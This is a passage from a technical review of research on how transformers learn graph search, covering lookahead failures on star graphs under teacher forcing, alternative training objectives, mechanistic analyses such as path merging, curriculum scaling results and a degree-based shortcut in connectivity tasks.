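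Teacherless training keeps the normal order but replaces the correct earlier vertices in the input with dummy tokens. The model then has to predict the whole path from the graph alone, so it cannot copy. It has to compute the rest of the path internally before it can output the first vertex. GPT-2 Large solved four of the six graph shapes tested this way, including one with two arms of length 9. Its accuracy rose first on the later vertices, which suggests that it learned to work backwards from the goal. But the objective is hard to learn. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph, Mamba solved none, and in most failed cases the models couldn't fit the training data.

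A less drastic version keeps teacher forcing and adds output heads that predict tokens further ahead. Developers already use this method, called multi-token prediction, to train large models such as DeepSeek-V3. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on 500,000 graphs with two arms of length 4. Predicting one extra token was enough to reach 100% accuracy, while next-token training stayed at 50%. The finished model doesn't use the extra heads and generates one token at a time as usual.

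They also proved how the extra head helps, using a stripped-down two-layer transformer on stars with two arms of length 2. The prompt ends with the goal followed by the start, and the model predicts from that last position:

1. The extra head must output the goal, which always stands one position back. This head reads directly from layer 1, so its errors teach layer 1 to fetch the preceding token.
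2. Layer 1 does the same in the edge list, so the position of each edge's second vertex now also contains the first.
3. Layer 2 finds the goal in the edge list and reads off the vertex before it, which is the right answer.

With next-token training alone, the error signal reaches layer 1 only through the untrained layer 2, which averages over all positions. The right answer is somewhere in the edge list but never one position back, so training pushes layer 1 away from the look-up that the task requires. This happens even though weights that solve the task exist. The proof covers only a single look-up, a case that Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary models to learn easily. For longer arms, the evidence is experimental. An eight-layer transformer trained on five arms of length 4 showed similar attention patterns.

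Masked objectives drop the fixed order of prediction. In *The Factorization Curse* (2024), Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues hide a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and train the model to fill them in from the rest. They found hints of better planning on a minimal path-finding task. The method amounts to a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills it in step by step, in any order. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that such models came close to perfect accuracy on stars with five arms, where a left-to-right model stayed at 1/b, but some runs stalled depending on how training started.

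Diffusion models succeed mostly by avoiding lookahead. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* shows that they fill in the path from the goal back to the start, so each step takes a single look-up. On a star graph with two arms of length 19, the model got 99.96% of vertices right when it filled in one per step, 75.6% at four per step, and 35.6% at eight. When they had to predict only the first vertex, without filling in the others, diffusion models needed about as many training examples as left-to-right models.

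Another approach changes the training data and keeps the next-token objective. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Trelawney, which copies a later stretch of the path to a point just before the first decision and puts it between special markers. The vertex before that stretch isn't visible yet, so the model can't reach the stretch by copying. On arms of length 4, accuracy rose from 50%, 20% and 5% to 100% for two, five and twenty arms, even when the model wrote the path directly without a subgoal. On two arms of length 9, accuracy stayed between 50% and 52% when the model answered directly, but rose to 91% when it first wrote its own subgoal, provided that the training subgoals had varied in position and length. On the longer arms, then, the method works by adding a short chain of thought.

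The best result without intermediate text on the original 200,000 examples is from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Their method, NextLat, adds a small network during training that predicts the transformer's final vector at the next position from its final vector at the current position and the next token. The network repeats this prediction enough times to get from the start vertex to the goal. This encourages the vector at the start vertex to contain the information needed later, including the rest of the path. Accuracy was close to 100% on graphs with two arms of length 9, with five of length 4, and with seven of length 6. Three rival methods that predict additional tokens each failed to solve at least one of these shapes. One of them was multi-token prediction, so its perfect score elsewhere may depend on more data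 or easier graphs.

### Too much help in the training data

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, accepts that the cheat absorbs the training signal but disputes that it is what makes the task unlearnable. In these experiments, small eight-layer transformers trained on a stream of up to 100 million graphs, which rules out memorizing a fixed set. Standard training still failed on nine vertices. Yet several modest changes made small stars learnable while keeping teacher forcing:

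- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier vertices in the input
- training on trees with side branches, then testing on stars
- naming a random vertex of the arm as the goal, instead of always its end
- mixing arms of different lengths in training

The last two changes leave the cheat available, so blocking it cannot be necessary. According to Frydenlund, the changes all break the task into smaller versions of itself. If the goal can be anywhere on the arm, it is sometimes one step from the start, sometimes two, and so on, so the model can learn a short search and extend it one look-up at a time. (The small transformer in the next section also trains on mixed lookaheads.) A star with fixed arms offers only the full-length problem. Predicting the later vertices could have supplied the easier versions, but the edge list and the correct previous vertex together make those predictions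 trivial. Frydenlund calls this adulterated supervision, meaning that the model fails because it gets too much help.

Results from Huang and colleagues fit this account. They replaced the star with a binary tree, in which every vertex on the path before the goal has two children, so the model can no longer find the next vertex by copying. Next-token training then improved with more data and larger models, though multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the absence of the copying cheat. But a tree also requires decisions at every distance from the goal, including easy ones near the end, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

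Frydenlund also questions whether the star tests planning at all. In one experiment, models first had to write the first and last vertex of every arm, in sorted order. They correctly produced one vertex of the first pair but couldn't connect it to its partner, although this only requires following a chain with no choices. Just 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm, not choosing between arms. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since a model would look ahead on a star in a single forward pass by chaining look-ups back from the goal. Still, Frydenlund's conclusion means we can learn little from the star about problems that require weighing real alternatives.

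None of Frydenlund's changes scaled well. Training succeeded less often as arms grew longer or more numerous, in tests that went up to five arms and a lookahead of 14. Success also depended heavily on details of the set-up. With the original fixed data set and prompt format, training on random goals succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs, so an experimenter who gave up sooner could easily have concluded that the task was impossible.

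### The same architecture with a different signal

The paper on discrete diffusion has the clearest test of whether architecture or supervision causes the failure. It also trained left-to-right transformers, with the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-Mini, on up to 50 million different graphs, 250 times as many as in the original experiment. These transformers failed to converge when the training loss covered only the path, but exceeded 95% in most settings when it also covered the edge list in the prompt. The architecture and number of examples were the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from the training signal. It is unclear why predicting a shuffled list of random edges helps. Perhaps it trains the model to match up vertices that occur in two edges.

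These transformers learned in two jumps, first single look-ups and then, after a long plateau, the full lookahead. The plateau made them much less efficient than diffusion models, and on some graphs even 50 million examples weren't enough. Larger models also plateaued, but for less time. Xu and colleagues, discussed in a later section, also find that small transformers can solve shallow stars.

Next-token training can work even on the first vertex alone if the graph is stored in the model's weights instead of given in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the edges of one large star and the paths to some of its end points. The models then predicted the first vertex for end points whose paths were not in the training data, with up to 100% accuracy on stars of up to 50,000 vertices.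 During training, the vectors for vertices on the same arm had moved close together, so the model could pick the neighbour of the start whose vector best matched the goal's. This cannot happen when every prompt contains a new graph, because the same number stands for a different vertex each time.

The original failure shows that a model can fit its training data perfectly under teacher forcing and still learn nothing about the decision that matters. It doesn't show that left-to-right transformers lack the capacity for lookahead, since GPT-2 Large scored 10.3% on ten-armed stars with teacher forcing but 97.8% with teacherless training. The architecture still accounts for some of the difficulty, because the causal mask makes the order of the edges matter. Frydenlund found that standard training succeeded on many small stars if the edges of each arm appeared in order, even when edges of other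 arms came between them.

It is less certain how much this matters for language models. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that teacher forcing may also hamper story-writing, where an author has to plan the ending before the beginning, but they tested neither stories nor very large models. Frydenlund expects complex tasks to suffer less, because small changes are enough to make the star learnable. Gains from the new objectives vary widely outside graphs. Huang and colleagues found that predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on an arithmetic puzzle. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text, and NextLat raised their average score on standard benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%.

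## A small transformer trained to search

A transformer can learn to search a graph in a single forward pass if its training examples require search over many different distances. Saparov and colleagues showed this with a six-layer model that picks the right next vertex almost every time on graphs of up to 41 vertices. The model learned from one vertex per graph, an approach that left GPT-2 Large at chance on star graphs, but its training set had varied lookahead and several thousand times as many graphs, and it had no causal mask. Saparov and colleagues also found that training failed more often as graphs grew and that larger models did not help. They concluded that scale alone will not produce robust search, but later experiments from the same research group suggest that this conclusion was too pessimistic.

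### Training graphs that require search

Each problem consists of a directed graph without cycles, a start vertex, and a goal vertex reachable from the start. The model must output the next vertex on a path to the goal. Its input holds 128 tokens. Each edge takes three tokens (a marker and two vertices) and the question takes five, which leaves room for 41 edges. The lookahead is therefore at most 20, on a graph with two arms of 20 edges each.

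Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs. One, which they call the naive distribution, produces random graphs. The generator puts the vertices in a row and gives each one up to four parents, picked at random from the vertices to its left. Most vertices get only one parent. The start and the goal are also picked at random.

Long lookaheads were very rare in the sample of ten million graphs mentioned earlier, which came from this distribution. A vertex's parent can be anywhere to its left, so one step back skips about half of the remaining row on average, and a route from the last of 41 vertices to the first typically has only about four steps. Besides a distant goal, a long lookahead requires at least one wrong branch that is as long as the right path and never meets it. A model trained on such graphs therefore sees very few examples that require deep search.

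The star distribution contains star graphs whose arms vary in number and length. The balanced distribution makes every lookahead equally common and tries to leave no way of answering without search. Its generator works as follows:

1. It draws a lookahead L and lays a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. It attaches one or more wrong chains to the start, each with L or L + 1 edges, so that none of them ends early.
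3. It adds a chain that leads into the start. Otherwise the start would be the only vertex without an incoming edge.
4. It adds more vertices, each with up to three parents and up to three children, and prefers to connect them to vertices that already have many edges. Otherwise every vertex after the start would have exactly one incoming edge.
5. It shuffles the vertex numbers.

Only the first two steps are needed to set the lookahead. Steps 3 and 4 remove regularities that a model could exploit.

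### Accuracy at each lookahead

The model uses the GPT-2 architecture with six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden width of 16 (not counting the separate slots in each vector for vertex numbers and positions). The generator produced new graphs throughout training, 883 million in total, and the experimenters removed any that appeared in the test set. An answer counted as correct if it was on any path to the goal.

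The table shows accuracy in percent. The last six columns are for balanced graphs with the given lookahead.

| Training graphs | Naive | Star | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
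| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The model trained on naive graphs scored 99% on new graphs of the same kind, but on other graphs its accuracy collapsed between lookaheads of 4 and 5. Accuracy appears to recover at larger lookaheads because the graphs are limited to 41 vertices. Once the lookahead reaches 14, only two full-length arms fit, so a guess is right about half the time.

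Training on stars of mixed sizes was enough for nearly all balanced graphs but not for naive ones, perhaps because no vertex in a star has more than one incoming edge, so the model never had to deal with paths that join. Only training on the full balanced distribution gave good results everywhere, with at least 96% accuracy at every lookahead.

A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 scored 99% at 13, 96% at 14, 84% at 15 and 67% at 16, and did no better than guessing from 17 on. Saparov and colleagues describe this as generalization to 13 and 14 but not beyond, although the decline is gradual.

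They also replaced the edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and trained small models to find the next step of a proof. Training went similarly, and larger graphs were again harder to learn.

### Reconstructing the algorithm from attention

High accuracy doesn't reveal how the model finds its answer. To work this out, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the flow of information through the model for one input at a time:

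1. They ran the model normally and recorded its attention weights and the score of its answer.
2. In the last layer, they changed each attention weight of the final token, first to zero and then to the largest value in its row. If the answer's score dropped by more than a threshold, they marked the weight as important. They tried large values as well because some tokens attend to everything except one token, and the missing attention is what conveys the information.
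3. They did the same in the earlier layers, looking for weights that affected either the answer or an important weight in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, they replaced one vertex number with an unused one, or blanked out one position, and checked whether the match between query and key changed. If it did, the look-up depended on that vertex or position.
5. Starting from the first layer, they kept only look-ups whose information could already have reached both tokens involved, and which led on to the answer.

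The result is a diagram showing which tokens passed information to which other tokens, and which vertices that information was about. Producing the diagram doesn't require guessing the algorithm in advance, but to interpret the diagrams, the researchers tested one hypothesis, which they call path merging.

In path merging, the vector for each vertex holds a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, attention looks up a vertex at the edge of this set and adds that vertex's own set. The table tracks three vertices in a star with the arms 0→1→2→3→4→5 and 0→6→7→8→9→10, where 0 is the start and 10 is the goal.

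| After layer | Set of vertex 6 | Set of vertex 8 | Set of vertex 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 8 | 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The first layer joins the two ends of every edge. In the second, vertex 6 adds vertex 7's set of reachable vertices, which contains 7 and 8, to its own. In the third, it adds the set of vertex 8, which now includes the goal, vertex 10. The final token then only has to pick the neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal, which is 6 rather than 1. All vertices extend their sets at the same time, including those on the wrong arm. The search can also run backwards, with each vertex storing the vertices that lead to it. In either direction, the distance covered can double with each layer, as in the theoretical constructions for connectivity.

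Saparov and colleagues count an example as explained by path merging if information about every vertex on the correct path reaches the final token through an unbroken series of merges. In the model trained on all lookaheads, path merging explained 92% to 99% of examples, depending on the lookahead. In an untrained model, it explained at most 5% and usually none, so the method doesn't find path merging in every model.

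But the same test also finds path merging in models that give wrong answers. Path merging explained 88% of examples with a lookahead of 5 for the model trained on naive graphs, which answered only 26% of such examples correctly. For the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, it explained 87% of examples with a lookahead of 17, where the model was guessing. The test only checks that the right vertices reach the final token, not that the model uses them to choose its answer. Path merging is well supported as a description of what these models compute, but it can't fully explain when they succeed. The paper allows that the models may also use other algorithms or heuristics.

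### Why the search stops short

If every merge doubled the length of a path, six layers would be more than enough for any graph in the experiment. One layer would read the edges, and the other five would extend a path to 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 edges. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 should then have handled lookaheads of 20.

Many of the model's merges are not maximal, that is, they don't combine the largest sets available at that layer. This can happen because a vertex usually occurs in several edges and so has several tokens, which may hold different sets. In the example, vertex 8 has one token in the edge 7→8 and another in 8→9. Suppose that after layer 2 one of these tokens holds 8, 9 and 10, while the other holds only 8 and 9. If vertex 6 copies from the second, its set ends at 9 after layer 3, and the model needs another layer to determine that this arm leads to the goal.

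Between 65% and 80% of the merges in this model were maximal. Saparov and colleagues explain that training did not require a higher share. A lookahead of 12 takes five layers with perfect doubling, so a six-layer model can still succeed when some merges are not maximal. On longer paths these shortfalls add up, and the information no longer arrives by the last layer.

This is plausible but doesn't fully explain the failure. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, only 69% to 86% of the merges were maximal, yet the model still solved nearly every problem. So imperfect merging doesn't prevent deep search as long as the training data includes it. It does explain why the ability doesn't extend to longer paths, as it would if the model had learned to double its reach with every merge. A direct test would be to train a model with so few layers that it has to make every merge maximal, then see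 whether it can search further beyond its training range.

### Two other learned mechanisms

Models trained on other kinds of graphs have learned different procedures. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters that writes the path from the root of a 16-vertex binary tree to a given leaf. After training on 150,000 trees, the model got 99.7% of paths entirely right on 15,000 new ones. Unlike Saparov's model, it has a causal mask and learned by ordinary next-token prediction, the method that failed on stars of a fixed shape. Random trees contain goals at many depths, which fits Frydenlund's view that mixing easier and harder problems makes search learnable.

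The model searches mainly by backward chaining. The first layer copies each edge's first vertex into the token of its second vertex, and copies the goal into the final token. Each later layer climbs one level by looking up the parent of the vertex the search has reached. With six layers, the model can climb at most five edges.

For longer paths, the model uses tokens whose content is no longer needed, such as commas, as working memory. At each of these tokens, it climbs from another vertex in parallel. The last layers join the resulting pieces of path in the final token. If even this isn't enough, the model favours children of the current vertex that are not leaves. This heuristic is often right, because a leaf can only be the correct next step if it is the goal.

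Brinkmann and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same vertex at the relevant height above the goal. If the head conveys only that vertex, the swap should make no difference. On paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. Disrupting the working-memory tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges, almost none at five, and a large effect beyond that. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the model trained on shuffled lists.

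Climbing one level per layer is much slower than doubling, but it is easy in a tree because every vertex has only one parent, so a search from the goal has only one path to follow. In a graph where several edges lead into a vertex, the same look-up would return several parents at once. This may partly explain why Saparov's models, which were trained on such graphs, kept sets of vertices instead.

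*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that find shortest paths without following edges step by step. The graphs were connected and undirected, with up to ten vertices. The models needed two layers to reach 99.42% accuracy on graphs that weren't in the training data.

The first layer seems to place the edges of the graph in a space where distance reflects how far apart they are in the graph. The placement resembles a standard one from spectral graph theory. It starts from the line graph, which has a vertex for every edge of the original and connects two of them if the edges share an end point. With A as the adjacency matrix of the line graph and D as the diagonal matrix of each vertex's number of neighbours, one computes the matrix

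D^(−1/2) · (D − A) · D^(−1/2)

and uses its eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues as coordinates for the edges. Closely connected edges end up near each other. The second layer attends to the edges at the current vertex and to those at the goal. The next step is then along whichever edge at the current vertex is nearest to any edge at the goal.

Cohen and colleagues programmed this procedure without a neural network and found a shortest path in 99.32% of cases, nearly the same as the model. Distances between edges in the model correlated at 0.92 with those in the spectral placement. This correlation is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a model could contain such distances without relying on them. But the hypothesis made a correct prediction about the model's width. To represent the matrix in full, the vectors should need more entries than the graph has edges, and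 a graph with ten vertices can have up to 45. Models with a width of 64 or more learned the task, and one with a width of 32 failed. A width of 32 was enough when the experimenters limited the graphs to 15 or 25 edges, but not 35.

This procedure only approximates the shortest path, and the model made most of its errors where many other paths were nearly as short. The model can work with only two layers because its vectors are wide enough to hold the whole graph, an example of trading width for depth as described in the theory of connectivity. A model that handled thousands of edges this way would need vectors thousands of entries long.

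### Whether larger models would help

In the first of two tests of scale, Saparov and colleagues kept the model at eight layers and increased the maximum graph size from 8 to 50 vertices, with 14 random seeds per size and 236 million training examples per run. A run counted as successful if it reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution. The share of successful runs fell towards zero as graphs grew, and even the best successful runs had higher error on larger graphs.

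They then fixed the graph size at 31 vertices and varied the width, which gave models with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters. In every case, the error first settled at a plateau and dropped later, if at all. Larger models reached the plateau sooner, but the time they took to leave it showed no clear pattern. Models with a causal mask and the position encoding common in current language models behaved the same way. The task was also no easier for larger models than for smaller ones when the models could write out their search.

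Saparov and colleagues conclude from this that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. The evidence for this broad claim is limited. The largest model had 60 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model, and each size was trained with only four seeds. The falling success rate also depends on the training budget. In the main experiment, a model with fewer layers learned to search graphs of 41 vertices after training on almost four times as many examples, in larger batches. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might still learn to search. As alternatives, they suggest looped transformers and curriculum learning, which starts with easy problems and gradually makes them harder.

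Theory gives reasons to expect a curriculum to help. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) analyses a task that chains k look-ups among N symbols. If training shows only final answers, a broad class of learning methods needs a number of examples that grows as N to a power proportional to k. If training instead covers one look-up, then two, then four and so on, a transformer of logarithmic depth can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in N and k. Merrill and Sabharwal also used a curriculum in their permutation experiments, because their models could not learn long sequences directly.

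Huang, Nickell and colleagues, including Saparov, tried a curriculum on pretrained language models in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026). The models had to name the next step of a proof made of invented words, without writing anything down first. Training began with lookaheads of up to 8, and the limit rose by 8 whenever a model got 98% of recent answers right. The pool of invented words grew with the limit.

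With the curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256. Without it, the model stalled at about 45% for the same compute. Direct training also succeeded up to a lookahead of 128, but it used 1.25 to 2.27 times as much compute as the curriculum. The curriculum had to raise the lookahead limit in small steps. When the limit rose by 64 at a time, the model got no further than 128, even though the theory allows the length to double at each stage.

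Size mattered in these experiments. The table compares four Pythia models, which differ mainly in size, after the same amount of compute (10²¹ operations). The ceiling, L_max, is the lookahead at which progress would stop, estimated by fitting the curve L = L_max · (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)^k)) to each model's progress. C is the compute spent so far, and C₀ and k are fitted constants.

| Parameters | Lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling |
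|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 9 | none (stuck at 9) |
| 410 million | 44 | 51 |
| 1.4 billion | 58 | 82 |
| 2.8 billion | 94 | 235 |

The earlier finding that scale doesn't help thus seems to apply to small models trained from scratch without a curriculum, rather than to transformers in general. Pretraining also reduced the compute Qwen3-0.6B needed to reach a lookahead of 35 by a factor of about 117, compared with starting from random weights. But larger models don't always do better. Qwen3-0.6B has a higher fitted ceiling (324) than Pythia models several times its size. Saparov's six-layer model, which was far smaller than any of these, handled lookaheads up to 20, while the smallest Pythia stopped at 9, though Saparov's model had the advantage of seeing the whole edge list at once, with a single token for every vertex.

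Whether a larger model does better also depends on the shape of the graph. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer models to store a single graph in their weights and answer whether one vertex leads to another. Larger models did better on grids but showed no comparable gain on graphs made of many separate chains. In a grid whose edges all point towards higher coordinates, one vertex leads to another exactly when none of its coordinates is larger than the other's, so a model can decide by comparing two short lists of numbers. There is no such simple test for separate chains.

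The graphs in the curriculum experiments were also easier than the balanced ones in some respects. The deepest problems consisted of two chains leaving the start, without the extra edges that make it hard to exploit regularities. When Huang, Nickell and colleagues allowed three or four chains, the lookahead reached within a fixed budget fell from 128 to 72 and 64, respectively. The fitted ceilings are also uncertain, especially for the largest Pythia model, which stopped training at a lookahead of 133. A curve without a ceiling predicted the length of its later stages equally well. The 1.4-billion-parameter model clearly slowed down, spending 42% of its compute on moving from a lookahead of 70 to 75.

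## When training data rewards a degree-counting shortcut

A transformer with enough layers to decide connectivity may still learn to guess the answer from each vertex's degree, the number of edges it has. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, trace this to training graphs whose paths are too long for the model to follow. When they removed those graphs, the same model learned to follow paths. The paper was published at ICML 2026 as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Its proofs apply to a simplified transformer and its experiments use small graphs, so it explains this failure in detail but not shortcuts in general.

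### Random graphs, chains and cliques

In the first experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide, for every pair of vertices in an undirected 20-vertex graph, whether a path connects them. Each token held one row of the adjacency matrix, and a positive output score for a pair meant "connected". The model used vectors with 512 entries and no causal mask. It trained on a billion random graphs in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. By design, no graph appeared twice, and about 10⁵⁷ graphs of this size exist, so memorization could hardly help.

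They measured exact-match accuracy, the share of graphs on which the model gets every pair right:

exact match = average over graphs of ∏ᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer for vertices i and j is right and 0 otherwise. This is a strict standard. A graph with 20 vertices has 190 pairs, so a model that got 99.9% of pairs right would score only about 83% if its errors were independent.

The model was almost perfect on new random graphs, but its score fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains or cliques (groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other). Ye and colleagues tried many training settings and added layers, but none of the models passed these tests.

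A score near zero doesn't mean that most pairs were wrong, since one wrong pair makes the whole graph count as wrong. The tests also cover less variety than they seem to. All graphs made of two ten-vertex chains are the same graph with different vertex numbers, and the trained models' answers hardly depended on the numbering, so a model tends to get all of these graphs right or all of them wrong. Still, a model that computed connectivity would pass both tests.

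Wang, Feng and colleagues had already tested on chains and cliques in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (2023), which introduced the NLGraph benchmark. They suspected that language models were counting how often the prompt mentions a vertex. They asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the two ends of a chain, which are connected but rarely mentioned, and about vertices in two separate dense clusters, which are unconnected but often mentioned. With worked examples that included reasoning steps, accuracy was 85.3% on ordinary graphs, 40.8% on chains and 85.0% on clusters. When the model had to reason step by step without examples, the pattern reversed, with 92.5% on chains and 52.5% on clusters. The right answer is always "yes" on chains and always "no" on clusters, so a general bias towards one answer could explain part of these results. Mention counting is therefore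 only one possible explanation for text-davinci-003's results, whereas Ye and colleagues could look for the shortcut in the weights of their model.

A lack of layers doesn't explain their model's failure. Any two vertices in a clique are one edge apart. The ends of a ten-vertex chain are nine edges apart, which is the farthest two layers can reach in the simplified model.

### Why each layer triples the reach

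The simplified model, called a disentangled transformer, has only attention layers. Each layer appends its output to the existing vectors as new entries, instead of adding it to them as an ordinary layer does, so the earlier contents stay readable. The model replaces negative attention scores with zero and divides all scores by n instead of making them add up to 1.

Let A be the adjacency matrix with ones on the diagonal, so that every vertex counts as its own neighbour. The (i, j) entry of Aᵏ is the number of k-step walks from vertex i to vertex j, where a step may stay in place. This entry is positive exactly when i and j are at most k edges apart.

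The input is h = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix. Row i therefore holds the number of vertex i, followed by a list of its neighbours. One layer computes scores from h·W·hᵀ, where W contains the learned weights, and multiplies them by h. If W is the identity matrix, then, leaving out the factor 1/n:

1. The scores are I·I + A·A = I + A², because A is symmetric in an undirected graph.
2. The layer's output is (I + A²)·[I, A] = [I + A², A + A³].

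The highest power has risen from 1 to 3. If the highest power before a layer is m, the scores contain A²ᵐ, and multiplying by Aᵐ gives A³ᵐ. After d layers, the highest power is 3^d. The final output adds up all the blocks, so a pair gets a positive score exactly when its distance is at most 3^d. The model is therefore right about every graph whose diameter is at most 3^d.

The table follows vertex 0 on the ten-vertex chain 0–1–2–…–9.

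| Layer | Row of vertex 0 before | Farthest vertex with an overlapping row | Row of that vertex | Row of vertex 0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 6 | 3 to 9 | 0 to 9 |

In the second layer, the rows of vertices 0 and 6 both contain vertex 3, so the pair gets a positive attention score. Vertex 0 then copies the row of vertex 6, which extends to vertex 9. The new path has three stretches of three edges each, from 0 to 3, from 3 to 6 and from 6 to 9.

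The construction by Merrill and Sabharwal and path merging both join only two known stretches at a time, so their reach doubles instead. Here a layer can join a third stretch because the graph is undirected. If the row of vertex 6 contains 3, then 6 and 3 each lead to the other. In a directed graph, overlapping rows would only show that two vertices both lead to a third, which doesn't establish a path between them. A layer could still compare one vertex's row with another vertex's number, but that would only double the reach unless the input also listed the edges backwards.

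The faster growth also takes a lot of space. Every vector must hold whole rows of n entries, and appending doubles its length in each layer, so it has 2^(d+1)·n entries after d layers. With 32 layers and 20 vertices, each vector would have about 170 billion entries.

### Why non-negative weights reach no further

Ye and colleagues also prove that no other choice of weights extends the reach if no weight is negative and the graph has at least (7/3)·3^d + 2 vertices. Without negative weights, later layers can't cancel a pair's positive score, so it stays positive to the end.

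In the first case, the model gives a positive attention score to two vertices with no path between them. Ye and colleagues take the earliest layer at which this happens on any graph and trace which parts of the graph caused it. They keep those parts, which contain at most 4·3^(d−1) vertices, and link the remaining vertices into a chain of 3^d + 1 edges. The model still makes the false connection, so it is wrong about a graph whose diameter exceeds 3^d.

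In the second case, the model makes no such mistake on any graph. A vertex can then receive information only from vertices whose rows overlap with its own, as in the table. Each layer joins at most three stretches, so a model with d layers cannot connect two vertices that are 3^d + 1 edges apart.

Trained models reached the same limit, although their weights could become negative. On random graphs with 24 vertices, a two-layer simplified model was at least 99% accurate for pairs up to 9 edges apart, but not for more distant ones. With three layers and 64 vertices, the limit was 27. The ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9. These results matter because the proof covers few of the experiments. It requires 9, 23 and 65 vertices for one, two and three layers, while most experiments used 8, 20 and 64.

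For ordinary transformers, the 3^d limit has been observed but not proved. The simplified model has no feed-forward modules, and Yehudai and colleagues showed that a constant number of layers is enough for connectivity if vectors are wide and these modules can compute any function. A vector with 512 entries has room for all 190 possible edges of a 20-vertex graph. Another training method might therefore produce a transformer that exceeds the limit.

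### An algorithm and a shortcut in the same weights

A good model should give the same answers when someone renumbers the vertices. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer has this property and no weight is negative, the weights take a very simple form. W consists of blocks of n × n numbers, and each block must equal

x·I + y·J

where J is the matrix filled with ones, and x and y are two learned numbers that can differ from block to block. Randomly initialized models with one, two and three layers all came close to this form in training, without any constraint that favoured it.

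In the block that compares neighbour lists, the first part gives the scores A·I·A = A². Each score counts the vertices that appear in both lists, so it is positive only if a path connects the pair. Over several layers, the first part produces the higher powers of A described above. Ye and colleagues call this part the algorithmic channel.

The second part, the heuristic channel, gives the scores A·J·A. The entry for vertices i and j is degree(i) × degree(j), where each degree counts the vertex itself. This product doesn't show which neighbours i and j have in common. In later layers, the heuristic channel multiplies similar counts for larger neighbourhoods.

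On random graphs, the product of two vertices' degrees is a useful clue to whether they are connected, because a vertex with many edges probably belongs to the largest connected part. On test graphs made of two ten-vertex cliques, the product is useless because every vertex has degree 10, so all pairs score 100 whether or not they are in the same clique. On test graphs made of two chains, it is misleading. Vertices at the ends have degree 2 and all others have degree 3, so the two ends of one chain score 4 while two inner vertices of different chains score 9, although only the first pair is connected.

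### How distant pairs strengthen the shortcut

Whether the shortcut survives depends on two opposing forces in training. In the theory, a pair with score z counts as connected with probability q = 1 − e^(−cz), where c is a positive constant. The loss is −log q for connected pairs and −log(1 − q) for unconnected ones. Raising z by a small amount therefore changes the loss at the rate

- +c for an unconnected pair
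- −c·(1 − q)/q for a connected pair

A larger weight in the heuristic channel raises the scores of all pairs to some extent. Call the rise Dᵢⱼ. Training reduces the heuristic weight if, averaged over the training graphs,

Σ(unconnected) Dᵢⱼ > Σ(connected) Dᵢⱼ·(1 − qᵢⱼ)/qᵢⱼ

and otherwise increases it. The factor (1 − q)/q is 0.01 for a connected pair with q = 0.99, 1 for a pair with q = 0.5, and 99 for a pair with q = 0.01. A few connected pairs that the model considers unlikely can thus outweigh many unconnected ones.

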